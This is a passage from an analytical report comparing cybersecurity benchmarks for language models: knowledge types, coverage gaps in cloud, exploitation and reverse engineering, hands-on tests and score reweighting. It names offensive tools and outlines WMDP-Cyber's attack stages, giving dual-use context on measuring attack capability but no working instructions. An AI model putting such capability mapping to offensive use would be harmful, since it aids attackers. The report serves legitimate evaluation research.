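| | Procedural | 8,004 | 72.4% |

A model could score 90.8% on SecBench's multiple-choice part by answering only the retention questions correctly. Jing and colleagues consider this high share of retention questions reasonable because multiple-choice questions tend to be short and to test what a model knows. A language model assigned the labels, and the example about the file-transfer service suggests that it labelled questions as reasoning even when they required very little. Anyone who remembers what "risk avoidance" means can answer that question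 in one step.

Multiple-choice question sets don't have to concentrate on definitions. CSEBenchmark is entirely multiple-choice, and nearly three-quarters of its questions are about procedures. Wang and colleagues explicitly asked GPT-4-Turbo for procedural questions. They gave it a description of each knowledge type and eight human-written examples, and told it to avoid the other types. The description of procedural knowledge called for specific steps, particularly for solving a problem in a defined scenario. Reviewers later found that only 7 of 11,468 questions were of the wrong type.

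The procedural share is large partly because the source manuals are long, though. Only 88 of the 345 knowledge points are procedural, but most of the questions come from them. Web and programming account for 4,738 of the 8,004 procedural questions, so a procedural question often tests knowledge of Python or SQL rather than of a security tool. Cloud security has no procedural questions.

Other sets seem closer to SecBench. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* describes the 2,000-question CyberMetric as a test of declarative knowledge, meaning facts that someone can state. It describes SecEval as a mix of recalling facts and applying security controls to concrete situations.

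### Models know more facts than procedures

On CSEBenchmark, every model did much worse on procedural questions than on the other two types. These are five of the twelve:

| Model | Factual | Conceptual | Procedural |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.85% | 94.84% | 81.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.24% | 94.26% | 81.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.67% | 92.58% | 76.14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.06% | 88.60% | 62.17% |
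| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.00% | 78.54% | 43.09% |

The published figures suggest that the choice of topics doesn't explain the gap, even though web and programming have only procedural questions and cloud has none. GPT-4o got about 6,550 procedural questions right, including 1,897 on the web and 2,258 on programming. That leaves 2,395 correct answers out of 3,266, or 73%, for procedures in the other subdomains, most of them in security itself. Web and programming questions therefore raised its procedural score, and the gap is wider for the procedures that matter most to a security team.

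At least one model scored 90% or more on 46 of the 88 procedural points, including everyday commands such as `ping` and `grep`. No model reached 80% on 24 others, most of which were specialized tools, such as Wireshark for inspecting network traffic, Metasploit for running exploits and Autopsy for examining disks. Wang and colleagues suggest that training data contains too little about such tools. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, however, because no model reached 80% on the difference between brute force and password spraying either.

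SecBench shows a smaller gap between its two labels. GPT-4o answered 91.8% of the multiple-choice retention questions correctly and 82.8% of the reasoning ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, scored 89.9% and 85.9%. Extra reasoning seems to have helped with the questions labeled reasoning, but it didn't help with procedures on CSEBenchmark, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5 points below DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. One would expect this if many procedural questions depend on remembering an exact detail. The comparison is a little unfair to R1, because Wang and colleagues tried only one style of prompt with it and kept the best of three for the other models.

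### Newer results depend on how the question is asked

All of those models are now old. Suryanto and colleagues tested GPT-5 on RedSage-Bench in January 2026, and the simple pattern of strong facts and weak procedures had gone:

| Part of RedSage-Bench | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.7% | 84.1% |
| Security frameworks | 86.5% | 82.3% |
| Offensive skills | 91.4% | 89.0% |
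| Command-line tools | 90.8% | 87.6% |
| Kali tools | 83.1% | 80.4% |

Every model tested, including much smaller ones, did best on offensive skills and worst on the tools in Kali, a version of Linux that comes with a large collection of security tools. If many of the skills questions resemble the one about ORDER BY, the high scores mostly show that models know what attack techniques are for. The scores don't establish that models are better at attacking than at remembering frameworks.

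The order changed when models had to write their own answers. Suryanto and colleagues also wrote 240 open-ended questions, divided evenly among knowledge, skills and tools, and had a language model grade the answers. Answers to the knowledge questions got the highest quality grades, followed by skills and then tools. The published comparison did not include GPT-5, so it is unclear whether the strongest models show the same order.

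In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) instead grouped tasks by the mental process they require, using Bloom's six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. They tested five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models did well at the lower levels and much worse when they had to evaluate a design or create a secure system. But the tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to open-ended course projects, so the change in format may explain part of the drop.

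### CyberCertBench: from general knowledge to one company's products

Keppler and colleagues published CyberCertBench in April 2026 to find out whether models that do well on general security questions also know the details that professionals need. It has four sets of certification questions, which the researchers compared with two older sets. They tested 45 models:

| Question set | Questions | Main content | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Best model |
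|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-80 | 80 | General security | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| MMLU Computer Security | 100 | General security | 88.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Cisco networking | 200 | Networking and security principles, with some Cisco details | 85.5% | 89.5% | 91.5% |
| General industrial security (Fortinet) | 43 | Concepts for protecting industrial systems | 88.4% | 76.7% | 88.4% |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | 53 | Terms, structure and methods of an industrial security standard | 69.8% | 73.6% | 81.1% |
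| Fortinet products | 141 | Configuring and managing one company's products | 53.2% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Each model saw five example questions before the real one and had to choose all the right options and no wrong ones. The study's standard for human experts is 80%, a typical pass mark for such exams, but it did not test any people. The best models pass the Cisco and general industrial sets comfortably. Only one model passes on ISA/IEC 62443, and none comes close to passing on Fortinet's products.

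Small differences on the shorter sets mean little. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to pass the ISA/IEC 62443 set, with 43 of 53 questions right, while its successor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, got 39.

The Fortinet result is too large to dismiss in this way, but it is odd. GPT-5 got only two more questions right than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 51.8%. On the Cisco questions, GPT-5 scored 85.5% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.0%. Keppler and colleagues think that models have seen little of Fortinet's proprietary documentation, which would explain why newer models hardly improved. Faulty answer keys would also explain it. The questions came from exam-sharing sites, and although the researchers checked them all by hand, they acknowledge that some errors may remain.

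The marking may also contribute to the drop, because many of the harder Fortinet questions have several right options and a partly right answer gets no credit. Keppler, Kunz and colleagues also calculated scores with partial credit in an earlier study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates*. Doing the same for the Fortinet questions would show how much of the drop comes from nearly right answers.

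### What makes a certification question hard

Keppler and colleagues also tried to describe what the hard questions have in common. They did this separately for each set:

1. They calculated the share of models that answered each question correctly.
2. They ranked the questions by this share and divided them into three equal groups: easy, medium and hard.
3. GPT-5 read some questions from each group and described how the groups differed. The researchers repeated this three times and had GPT-5 combine the results.
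4. GPT-5 then used the descriptions to sort questions that had been kept aside, and the researchers compared its choices with the real groups.

According to the descriptions, easy questions ask for a single fact, such as what an acronym stands for or which port a service uses. Medium questions require applying a principle to a situation. Hard questions require exact knowledge of a company's commands or a formal standard.

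The descriptions predicted difficulty poorly. GPT-5's sorting had an average F1 score of 39.0%, where 100% would be perfect and random guessing gives 33.3%. F1 accounts for both questions wrongly put in a group and questions wrongly left out. Descriptions that GPT-5 wrote without knowing which questions were hard did almost as well, at 36.7%. On CyberMetric-80, the result was worse than guessing, probably because the set has too few hard questions to divide into meaningful groups.

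In these examples, too, difficulty doesn't depend simply on whether a question tests a definition or a practical skill. One hard question asks which activities belong to the "assess" phase in ISA/IEC 62443, a definition that few people outside industrial security would know. One medium question involves a procedure, shortening an IPv6 address. Together with CSEBenchmark's results for `ping` and Metasploit, these examples suggest that obscurity matters at least as much as the type of knowledge. Separating the two effects would require comparing common and obscure definitions with common and obscure procedures.

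### Does a question about a procedure only test memory of the manual?

Wang and colleagues took their procedural questions from official documentation and tutorials. Such questions may test whether a model remembers those sources rather than whether it can carry out the procedures. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) provides a good way to test this.

KaliBench gives a model a request in ordinary English, and the model has to write the command that carries it out. The test has 5,000 requests covering 1,642 Kali tools. A program compares the tool, options and values in the answer with a reference command, without running either. The researchers tested each openly available model under three conditions:

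| Help given | Right tool | Entire command right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 22.3% |
| A list of 20 tools that includes the right one | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| The list and the tools' documentation | 94.6% | 73.1% |

These results are averages over 24 model configurations. The list nearly eliminated errors in choosing a tool but did little to fix the rest of the command. Adding the documentation cut the error rate from 72% to 27%. Most failures therefore happened because the models didn't remember the documentation, since they could usually write the command once they had it. The skeptic is largely right, even about a test in which models write real commands.

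Memory isn't everything, because models still got more than a quarter of the commands wrong with the documentation in front of them. Multiple choice also tests a weaker form of memory than writing a command does. Several models took both KaliBench and the Kali part of RedSage-Bench:

| Model | Multiple-choice questions on Kali tools | Commands without help | Commands with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
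| Qwen3-32B | 80.4% | 20.6% | 79.8% |
| RedSage-8B-Ins | 80.3% | 19.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 18.3% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.4% | 12.5% | 62.7% |

The two tests have different questions, and blind guessing scores 25% on one and almost nothing on the other, but guessing explains only a small part of the 60-point gap. Common mistakes included inventing command-line options and writing `--symlink` instead of `--symlinks`. A multiple-choice question hides such mistakes because the correct spelling appears among the answers. However, KaliBench may score a model too low when the model has no list of tools to choose from, because two tools can sometimes do the same job and only one matches the reference.

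Exact commands are also hard to turn into reliable test questions. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-Max write about 27,700 requests and commands from official documentation. More than half of the commands they inspected by hand contained invented or misspelled options. After they checked the set several times and removed near-duplicates, 8,504 pairs remained. By comparison, reviewers found wrong answers in about 3% of the questions that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for CSEBenchmark. Benchmark makers who use a language model to write questions therefore have a practical reason to prefer definitions.

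Newer models do much better without help. GPT-5.6-Sol got 61.7% of the commands exactly right, compared with 41.3% for GLM-5.2, the best openly available model. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.0%, but it answered only 3,675 of the 5,000 requests and got 59.9% of those right. Li and colleagues suggest that the companies' safety restrictions affected how many requests each model answered. A low score on questions about security tools may therefore partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

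An assistant that can open a manual or run a tool's help command doesn't need to remember every option, so its score with documentation is a better guide to its work than its unaided score. If a team plans to use a model without such access, the unaided score is more relevant, and 80% on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that the model can write the commands.

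## Where exploitation, reverse engineering and cloud attacks are missing

The common question sets have few questions on cloud security and hardly any on reverse engineering. They have more on breaking into systems, but many of those seem to test whether a model recognizes a technique or knows a ready-made tool, rather than whether it could find a new weakness. These are the counts for five of the main sets:

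| Question set | Cloud security | Penetration testing | Reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric (2,000 questions) | 37 (1.9%) | No separate count | No separate count |
| CTIBench-MCQ | 90 (3.6%) | No separate count | No separate count |
| SecEval | 117 (5.5%) | 475 (22.3%) | None |
| SecBench | about 2,150 (4.8%) | No separate domain | No separate domain |
| CSEBenchmark | 219 (2.0%) | Spread over many knowledge points | One of 345 knowledge points |

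The first three cloud figures come from IBM's labels, and all other figures come from the topics defined by each set's makers. A set with no separate count for a subject may still include questions on it.

### Cloud attacks

An expert in cloud attacks knows how providers such as Amazon and Microsoft control access to rented servers, storage and applications. A stolen key or an overly broad permission can be enough to reach a company's data, even if every server is up to date. The expert can read a company's permission settings, work out which accounts can reach which data, and recognize from the logs when someone has misused an account.

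Cloud security makes up only 334 of the 19,716 labels (1.7%) across the nine tests in IBM's *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*. None of the CISSP practice questions has a cloud label. If the 80-question version of CyberMetric has the same mix as the 2,000-question version, it contains one or two cloud questions.

Even these counts probably overstate how much the tests cover cloud attacks, because IBM's cloud category also covers privacy and compliance, and none of its listed subtopics is about attacks. For example, one of CyberMetric's 37 cloud questions could be about a privacy rule for customer records. IBM researchers compiled the test with the highest proportion of cloud labels (4.4%) from ATT&CK, so its 52 cloud questions are more likely to be about attacks.

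SecBench has by far the most cloud questions, but few people can use them. The public release has only 661 multiple-choice questions in English. If 4.8% of those cover the cloud, that would be about 32 questions.

CSEBenchmark, by Wang and colleagues, has 75 factual and 144 conceptual questions on the cloud, but no procedural ones. GPT-4o answered all but six of the 219 correctly, a score of 97.26%. One of the topics is infrastructure as a service, which means renting servers and storage instead of buying them. A model can explain that idea perfectly without knowing how an intruder would use a stolen key.

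The cloud questions also seem to have been easy. All 12 models scored above 80% on them, including Llama-3.2-3B, which scored only 53% on the whole set. GPT-4o scored about 95% on factual and conceptual questions across the set, and its cloud result is only slightly higher than that. If 72% of the cloud questions had been procedural, as in the whole set, and GPT-4o had scored its usual 82% on those, its cloud score would have been about 86%, almost the same as its overall 85%.

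Jing and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 90.0% on SecBench's cloud questions and 91.0% overall, which also suggests that it had no special strength in cloud security.

### Exploitation

Exploitation means using a weakness to make a system do something its owner didn't intend. An expert can find the weakness, judge whether an attacker could reach it, and write an exploit that gets past the system's protections. The WMDP paper (Li et al.) notes that this work can take years for a valuable target. Once somebody has packaged the exploit in a tool, people with much less skill can use it. A question about using the tool therefore tests far less expertise than one about finding the weakness.

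*SecEval* lists 475 questions on penetration testing, or 22.3% of the set. It also has 334 on vulnerabilities and 48 on memory safety, with some overlap. Because the penetration testing questions are based on ATT&CK and D3FEND, many are probably about recognizing a technique or choosing a countermeasure.

The scores on SecEval fit this explanation. SecEval tested ten models in 2023, and nine of them did better on penetration testing than on any other topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 72% on penetration testing but only 44% on memory safety, which covers the kind of programming error behind many difficult exploits. SecEval has just 48 memory safety questions, so the 44% has a margin of error of about 14 points, but the 28-point gap is twice that. SecEval's high count of penetration testing questions therefore doesn't mean that it thoroughly tests the knowledge needed to write exploits.

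CSEBenchmark has many questions on attack tools. Its security subdomain includes 2,451 procedural questions on 46 knowledge points, among them Metasploit, John the Ripper and Aircrack-ng, which tests wireless networks. Other points cover GTFOBins and LOLBAS, which list ordinary programs that intruders misuse. This is useful practical knowledge, but most of it concerns existing tools and methods.

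CS-Eval has a category for vulnerability management and penetration testing, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it could expand into areas such as kernel exploitation. Their published example from the category is about repairing a program. The model is given a function that fetches a record without checking whether the user's group may see it. It is also given the missing check and must choose which of four places in the function to insert it.

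That question is a much better test than asking for a definition because it requires reading code and understanding the flaw, but it covers only defensive work. GPT-4 scored 89.63% in this category, and that single score doesn't separate performance on attacking systems from performance on managing and repairing them.

### Reverse engineering

A reverse engineer analyzes a compiled program by reading its machine instructions, identifying how it stores data, and working out its purpose despite attempts to hide it.

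None of SecEval's nine topics, SecBench's nine domains or IBM's ten categories is devoted to reverse engineering. SecEval doesn't cover the subject at all, and lists both reverse engineering and malware analysis among the gaps it aims to fill. Yu and colleagues include the analysis of compiled programs and malware among the practical uses that CS-Eval is meant to cover.

CSEBenchmark has one knowledge point on introductory reverse engineering, and the best model scored between 80% and 90% on it. Procedural points in the security subdomain average 53 questions each. If this point is typical, it makes up about 0.5% of the whole set, although the actual share depends on the length of the source text. Introductory knowledge is also far short of the skill needed to analyze unfamiliar malware.

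Wang and colleagues found a weakness in forensics and reverse engineering when they matched models to jobs. For a position on Microsoft's red team, the best model scored 75 out of 100 on the two subjects combined. Models also did badly on forensic tools, which may explain part of the weakness.

Realistic material can be too long for some models to handle. The IBM paper describes CyberSOCEval, a 2025 test with multiple-choice questions about malware. The model reads a report from a sandbox, an isolated computer on which analysts run a suspicious program and record what it does. The full prompts can reach 128,000 tokens, and the shortened ones have about 32,000. IBM didn't report results for this part because it had trained its models on texts of at most 8,000 tokens.

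CyberSOCEval shows that multiple-choice questions can involve real evidence about malware, but it doesn't fill the gap in reverse engineering. The sandbox has recorded what the program did, while a reverse engineer often has to work that out from the code.

### WMDP-Cyber: from reconnaissance to control

WMDP-Cyber has the exploitation and reverse engineering questions that the general sets lack. Li and colleagues planned its 1,987 questions around four stages of an attack:

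| Stage | What the attacker does | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Basic concepts and ways of finding information |
| Weaponization and vulnerability discovery | Finds weaknesses and writes exploits | Source code, assembly code, files, network packets, security tools and very simple exploit writing |
| Exploitation | Uses an exploit to get into the target | Common tools such as Metasploit |
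| Post-exploitation | Keeps control without being noticed | Common tools such as Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz |

Assembly code is a readable form of a program's machine instructions, so the second stage includes the basics of reverse engineering. Li and colleagues emphasized this stage because it is often the hardest part of an attack and because they expected language models to be especially helpful with it.

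Their results suggest that this knowledge was harder for models than what most other sets test. Mixtral-8x7B, a freely downloadable model from Mistral, scored 52% on WMDP-Cyber. It scored 74% on CSEBenchmark and 92% on that set's cloud questions, even though CSEBenchmark requires a model to get each question right 20 times.

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of hazard to decide what to leave out of WMDP. The lowest level is general knowledge that they want models to keep, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. The middle level, which WMDP tests, includes reverse engineering. The highest level covers capabilities such as attacking a power grid, which they leave out.

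The middle-level questions test knowledge that leads up to an attack, resembles it or is part of it. For example, a cyber weapon needs a way to spread, a trigger and a payload, the part that does the damage. A question can cover one of these components without describing a working weapon.

Li and colleagues then filtered the questions:

1. Specialists flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the researchers removed it immediately.
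2. For biology and chemistry, two more specialists checked every question. The cyber questions didn't go through this step, because most of the concerns were about the other two subjects.
3. Outside lawyers helped the researchers check that publication complied with US export controls.

The decision to test components probably shaped WMDP-Cyber more than the removals did, since its filter was the lighter one. The result is a reasonable compromise for a public set, which needs some hazardous knowledge to measure whether a model has it but would help attackers if it included the most dangerous questions and answers.

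WMDP-Cyber doesn't appear to cover the cloud much. Its paper doesn't mention cloud services in its account of the four stages, and the tools it names for the last stage are mainly for controlling computers and company networks.

### TACTL: one attack from start to finish

MITRE's Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL) places its multiple-choice questions in a realistic attack scenario. *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2024) presents one in which an intruder tries to gain control of a company's network. An expert in attacking systems wrote the scenario, and some details can change each time so that models can't rely on memorized answers.

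The scenario covered all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time and 46 of its techniques. The numbers seem to have changed slightly since then. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* reports 30 questions on 44 techniques and mentions a larger version called TACTL-183.

The questions are based on ATT&CK, so anyone can check which tactics and techniques they cover. That is a clear advantage over a large set with a vague label such as "application security". But 30 questions allow only about two per tactic, and the 46 techniques they cover are at most about a fifth of the 227 that ATT&CK now lists.

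*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), which describes MITRE's wider framework for testing offensive skills, reports that DeepSeek-R1 was the first model to answer more than 90% of the TACTL questions correctly. On a 30-question test, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so small differences between strong models would mean little. A score this high also leaves little room for newer models to improve.

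### RedSage-Bench: 10,000 questions on offensive skills

RedSage-Bench's quotas assign a third of its 30,000 multiple-choice questions to offensive skills. Those 10,000 questions are 21 times as many as SecEval has on penetration testing and five times as many as WMDP-Cyber has in total.

However, Suryanto and colleagues describe no quota for cloud or reverse engineering questions within that third, so either topic could still be rare. Most of the 10,000 questions could also be about attacks on websites, a common subject of the hacking tutorials among their sources.

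In their comparison of earlier benchmarks, Suryanto and colleagues classify SecEval, CyberMetric, CS-Eval and SecBench as testing knowledge but neither skills nor tools. This is too harsh, at least for CS-Eval, which includes placing a repair in a faulty program, a task that takes some skill. The comparison also leaves out CSEBenchmark, which has thousands of procedural questions, many of them about tools. Many question sets neglect offensive practice, but RedSage-Bench was not the first large one to cover it.

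### The case for hands-on tests

One defense of these gaps is that practical tasks test attack skills better than written questions do, which is largely right for exploitation and reverse engineering. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* describes 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each provides a compiled program, a recording of network traffic or a website to break into. A model can't solve such a puzzle by guessing among four options, and a program can check the flag.

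Experiments with people also suggest that knowledge alone isn't enough. In earlier research by the think tank RAND, people attempting offensive tasks got no statistically significant benefit from AI help, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. But in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that by April 2026, AI agents, which can use tools and carry out a series of steps by themselves, had made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

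By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 had already scored above 90% on TACTL in February 2025. The comparison is loose because the RAND studies and TACTL measured different things, but with scores already near the maximum, a written test had little room to show such a large change in practical ability. Hands-on tests are a better way to find out whether a model can carry out an attack.

But those tests have gaps in coverage too. Li and colleagues point out that practical evaluations often examine a small number of specific dangers, so a model that fails them may still be dangerous in ways they don't test. Amazon's 40 challenges can cover only a fraction of the known attack techniques. Their description also mentions no cloud accounts, so relying on a pool like this one to test cloud attacks could leave those attacks untested.

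Hands-on tests can also be too simple. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that traditional benchmarks rely on isolated tasks and miss the planning and uncertainty of a real attack, in which one step depends on another. Kouremetis and colleagues make the related criticism that capture-the-flag tests are usually all-or-nothing, so a model that completes nine of ten steps gets the same zero as one that can't begin.

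Test makers can plan the coverage of practical tasks the same way they plan the coverage of written questions. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) includes a challenge built from a single ATT&CK technique, taking over someone else's remote connection. GPT-4o completed it in at least one attempt. A collection of such tasks could show which techniques a model can carry out, although each task takes much more work to build than a written question.

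### What written questions can still add

When a model fails a practical task, the result doesn't show what it was missing. It may not have known the technique, or it may have known it and made a mistake in a command. Wang and colleagues used written questions to look for missing knowledge and then checked whether supplying it helped:

1. They found the knowledge points on which a model scored below 90% in CSEBenchmark.
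2. They collected the questions and answers on those points in a searchable database.
3. They gave the model another try at items it had got wrong in three other tests, this time with the five most relevant questions and answers.

Two of these tests, VulDetectBench and SecLLMHolmes, are about finding vulnerabilities in code, and the third is CTIBench-RCM, the flaw-matching task. The table shows the proportion of earlier mistakes that each model corrected:

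| Model | VulDetectBench | SecLLMHolmes | CTIBench-RCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78% | 31% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 25% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 25% | 9% |

In one case, questions about pointers, which are references to memory locations, helped smaller models recognize unsafe memory handling. This suggests that written questions can identify knowledge gaps that matter in real code, and that such gaps explain fewer of the mistakes stronger models make.

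The true benefit may be smaller than the table suggests, because Wang and colleagues retested only the items each model had got wrong. If the extra text only made a model more likely to call code vulnerable, it would correct some mistakes but could also make right answers wrong. Wang and colleagues also don't describe comparing the extra text with unrelated text or a plain second attempt. A fairer test would rerun every item under all three conditions.

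Written questions can also cover many topics with little setup. A practical test of cloud security may need working accounts, realistic data and a safe place to attack. A question writer could instead list the permissions of four accounts and ask which one can read a confidential file. The model would have to reason about how the permissions combine, and the question would contain no attack instructions. A set could include hundreds of these questions with different services and mistakes, and practical tests could then focus on whether models can apply the same knowledge.

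## How the mix of questions changes a model's score

Adding cloud questions to a set changes a model's score only if the model does better or worse on them than on the rest. The size of the change depends on what share of the new set they make up and how much the model's scores on the two groups differ.

### The formula and its limit

If each question belongs to one domain, a model's overall score is the sum of *w* × *a* over all domains, where *w* is a domain's share of the questions and *a* is the model's accuracy in it. The estimate for SecBench uses this formula. Reweighting keeps the accuracies but replaces the shares with those of a target mix.

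Take the imaginary set from the first section, with 40% governance and 2% cloud security. Suppose a model answers 95% of the governance questions correctly, 60% of the cloud questions and 85% of the others:

| Weights | Governance | Cloud security | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The set itself | 40% | 2% | 58% | 88.5% |
| Cloud team's target | 10% | 30% | 60% | 78.5% |
| Audit team's target | 45% | 5% | 50% | 88.3% |

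The auditors can use the published score as it stands, but the cloud team would overestimate the model by 10 points.

There is a limit to how much a new mix can change a score. Call the new shares *v* and the total variation distance between the two mixes *D*. Then:

1. The change in score is the sum of (*v* − *w*) × *a* over all domains.
2. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so some domains gain a total share of *D* and others lose the same amount.
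3. The gains can add at most *D* × the best domain's accuracy, and the losses must remove at least *D* × the worst domain's accuracy.

The score can therefore rise by at most

*D* × (best accuracy − worst accuracy),

and the same reasoning in reverse gives the same limit for a fall. In the example, the cloud team's target is 0.30 away from the set and the model's accuracies span 35 points, so the limit is 10.5 points. The actual change of 10 is close to it because nearly all the share moves from the model's best domain to its worst.

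The limit can also show when the mix does not explain a difference between two scores. In the standardized tests by Berriche and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 96.0% on 500 CyberMetric questions and 78.5% on CTIBench-MCQ, a gap of 17.5 points. The distance between the two sets is 0.41, calculated from the labels in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*. The mix alone could produce that gap only if GPT-5.4's accuracy differed by at least 43 points between its best and worst domains, which seems unlikely for a model this strong. Most of the gap probably has another cause, such as harder questions within the same domains, though the comparison is rough because the distance counts labels and comes from the 2,000-question CyberMetric.

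### Reweighting CSEBenchmark

Wang and colleagues publish accuracies for twelve models in seven subdomains, so anyone can reweight the subdomains. The reweighted scores below are new calculations from their table, not results they report.

| Subdomain | Share of questions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security skills and knowledge | 34.0% | 80.26% | 74.79% | 74.57% |
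| Programming | 23.0% | 89.04% | 85.29% | 84.15% |
| Web | 19.9% | 86.15% | 79.16% | 80.79% |
| Operating systems | 10.0% | 82.67% | 79.87% | 74.37% |
| Networking | 9.6% | 92.39% | 89.86% | 88.64% |
| Cloud | 2.0% | 97.26% | 96.80% | 95.43% |
| Fundamental IT skills | 1.5% | 95.65% | 91.93% | 91.30% |
| **Published overall score** | | 85.42% | 80.62% | 80.00% |
| **Equal weight for each subdomain** | | 89.1% | 85.4% | 84.2% |

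Averaging GPT-4o's seven subdomain accuracies, weighted by the number of questions in each, gives its published score of 85.42%. The same calculation reproduces the published score of every other model except DeepSeek-R1, whose subdomain accuracies give 80.72% instead of 80.62%, probably because one of them is a misprint.

Equal weights raise GPT-4o's score by 3.6 points. The distance between the two mixes is 0.34 and GPT-4o's accuracies span 17 points, so its score could have changed by at most 5.8 points. All twelve models gain, from 3.5 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 8.9 for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracies span 36 points, so a change in the mix can change its score more.

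Equal weighting raises the scores because the three subdomains with the fewest questions are also the easiest. They are easy partly because their facts come from short sources, and models answer questions about those sources well. Equal weighting also raises the cloud subdomain's share of the score from 2% to 14%, but all of its questions are still about facts and concepts, so the higher score is no better as a measure of expertise.

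Equal weighting can also lower scores. On SecBench, by Jing and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 90.99% overall, but giving the nine domains equal weight reduces that to 90.2%. GPT-4o scored worst in SecBench's smallest domain, basic software and hardware, at 84.43%.

CSEBenchmark's 345 knowledge points might seem a more natural basis for the weights, since they list what an expert should know. But the result depends on how one groups them:

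| Weights for GPT-4o's accuracies | Score |
|---|---|
| Questions in each subdomain (as published) | 85.4% |
| Knowledge points in each subdomain | 85.5% |
| Equal for each subdomain | 89.1% |
| Knowledge points of each type (factual, conceptual, procedural) | 91.5% |

The scores in the second and fourth rows differ by 6 points, even though both rows use the same 345 knowledge points. Only 26% of the knowledge points in the security subdomain are procedural, but they account for 65% of its questions. Weighting by type removes this imbalance, but weighting by subdomain does not, because reweighting corrects only imbalances between the chosen categories. Correcting those within categories as well would require weighting the accuracy on each of the 345 knowledge points individually.

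### When the order of models changes

Weighting the domains equally leaves all twelve models in the same order. Two models can swap places only if the lower-ranked one scores higher in at least one domain and the mix of questions shifts far enough towards that domain.

In the published figures, Llama-3.1-70B leads DeepSeek-R1 only on web questions, by 1.6 points. If the other subdomains kept their relative sizes, web questions would need to make up more than 40% of the set, about twice their present share, before Llama came out ahead overall. That reversal would mean little, because Llama's lead on web questions is only 36 questions out of 2,202, which could be chance, and DeepSeek-R1's overall lead is just as uncertain.

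Models that do well in one area of security usually do well in the others. Berriche and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scales that account for most of the variation in a table of scores. Across ten models and 23 tasks from eight benchmarks, a single scale accounted for 95.25% of the variation, so most of the tasks separated strong models from weak ones in much the same way.

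This suggests that the choice of topics seldom changes which models look strong overall. But the ten models ranged from GPT-5.4 to small specialized ones, and such large differences in general ability can hide smaller differences between topics. A buyer choosing between two similar models still needs to compare them by topic.

### Matching models to six jobs

Wang and colleagues matched their knowledge points to six advertised jobs. For example, Amazon wanted a security engineer with experience in systems, network or application security. The researchers matched this job to points such as Linux security concepts, types of denial-of-service attack and common attacks on websites. A model's match score for a job was its accuracy on that job's points.

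They also grouped the points for each job into areas of competence. The last column shows the weakest area they report and the best score that any model achieved in it:

| Position | Best match | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|
| Google senior intelligence analyst | GPT-4o | Security tools, 70 |
| Google red team security consultant | GPT-4o | Offensive security and red teaming, 79 |
| Amazon privacy engineer | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | Incident response and security specializations, 76 |
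| Amazon security engineer | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | Security operations and incident response, 73 |
| Amazon ISC security engineer | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | None below 80 |
| Microsoft red team security engineer | Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o | Forensics and reverse engineering, 75 |

No model reached 90% for any of the jobs. The ranking for each job was close to the overall ranking, and GPT-4o was always first or joint first. An employer who chose the model with the highest overall score would have done as well as one who studied the job requirements. The breakdown was more useful for showing where a model would need help. For example, the Google analyst's work depends on security tools, and even the best model scored only 70 on that topic.

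The match scores may still have inherited CSEBenchmark's imbalance. Wang and colleagues do not make clear whether they averaged the scores for the knowledge points or pooled all the questions. If they pooled them, the match score for a job that required Python and a dozen security concepts would depend mostly on Python, because programming has about 423 questions per point. The matching also relied on the researchers' judgment of a few advertisements.

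### Newer models are more even

The models in CSEBenchmark's published results date from early 2025 or before. Berriche and colleagues tested a more recent group in spring 2026. These are four of their models' scores on RedSage-Bench under standardized marking, with overall scores calculated from the five parts:

| Part of RedSage-Bench | Share of questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma-4 | Qwen3.6 |
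|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 16.7% | 90.2% | 90.7% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Security frameworks | 16.7% | 88.1% | 90.2% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Offensive skills | 33.3% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
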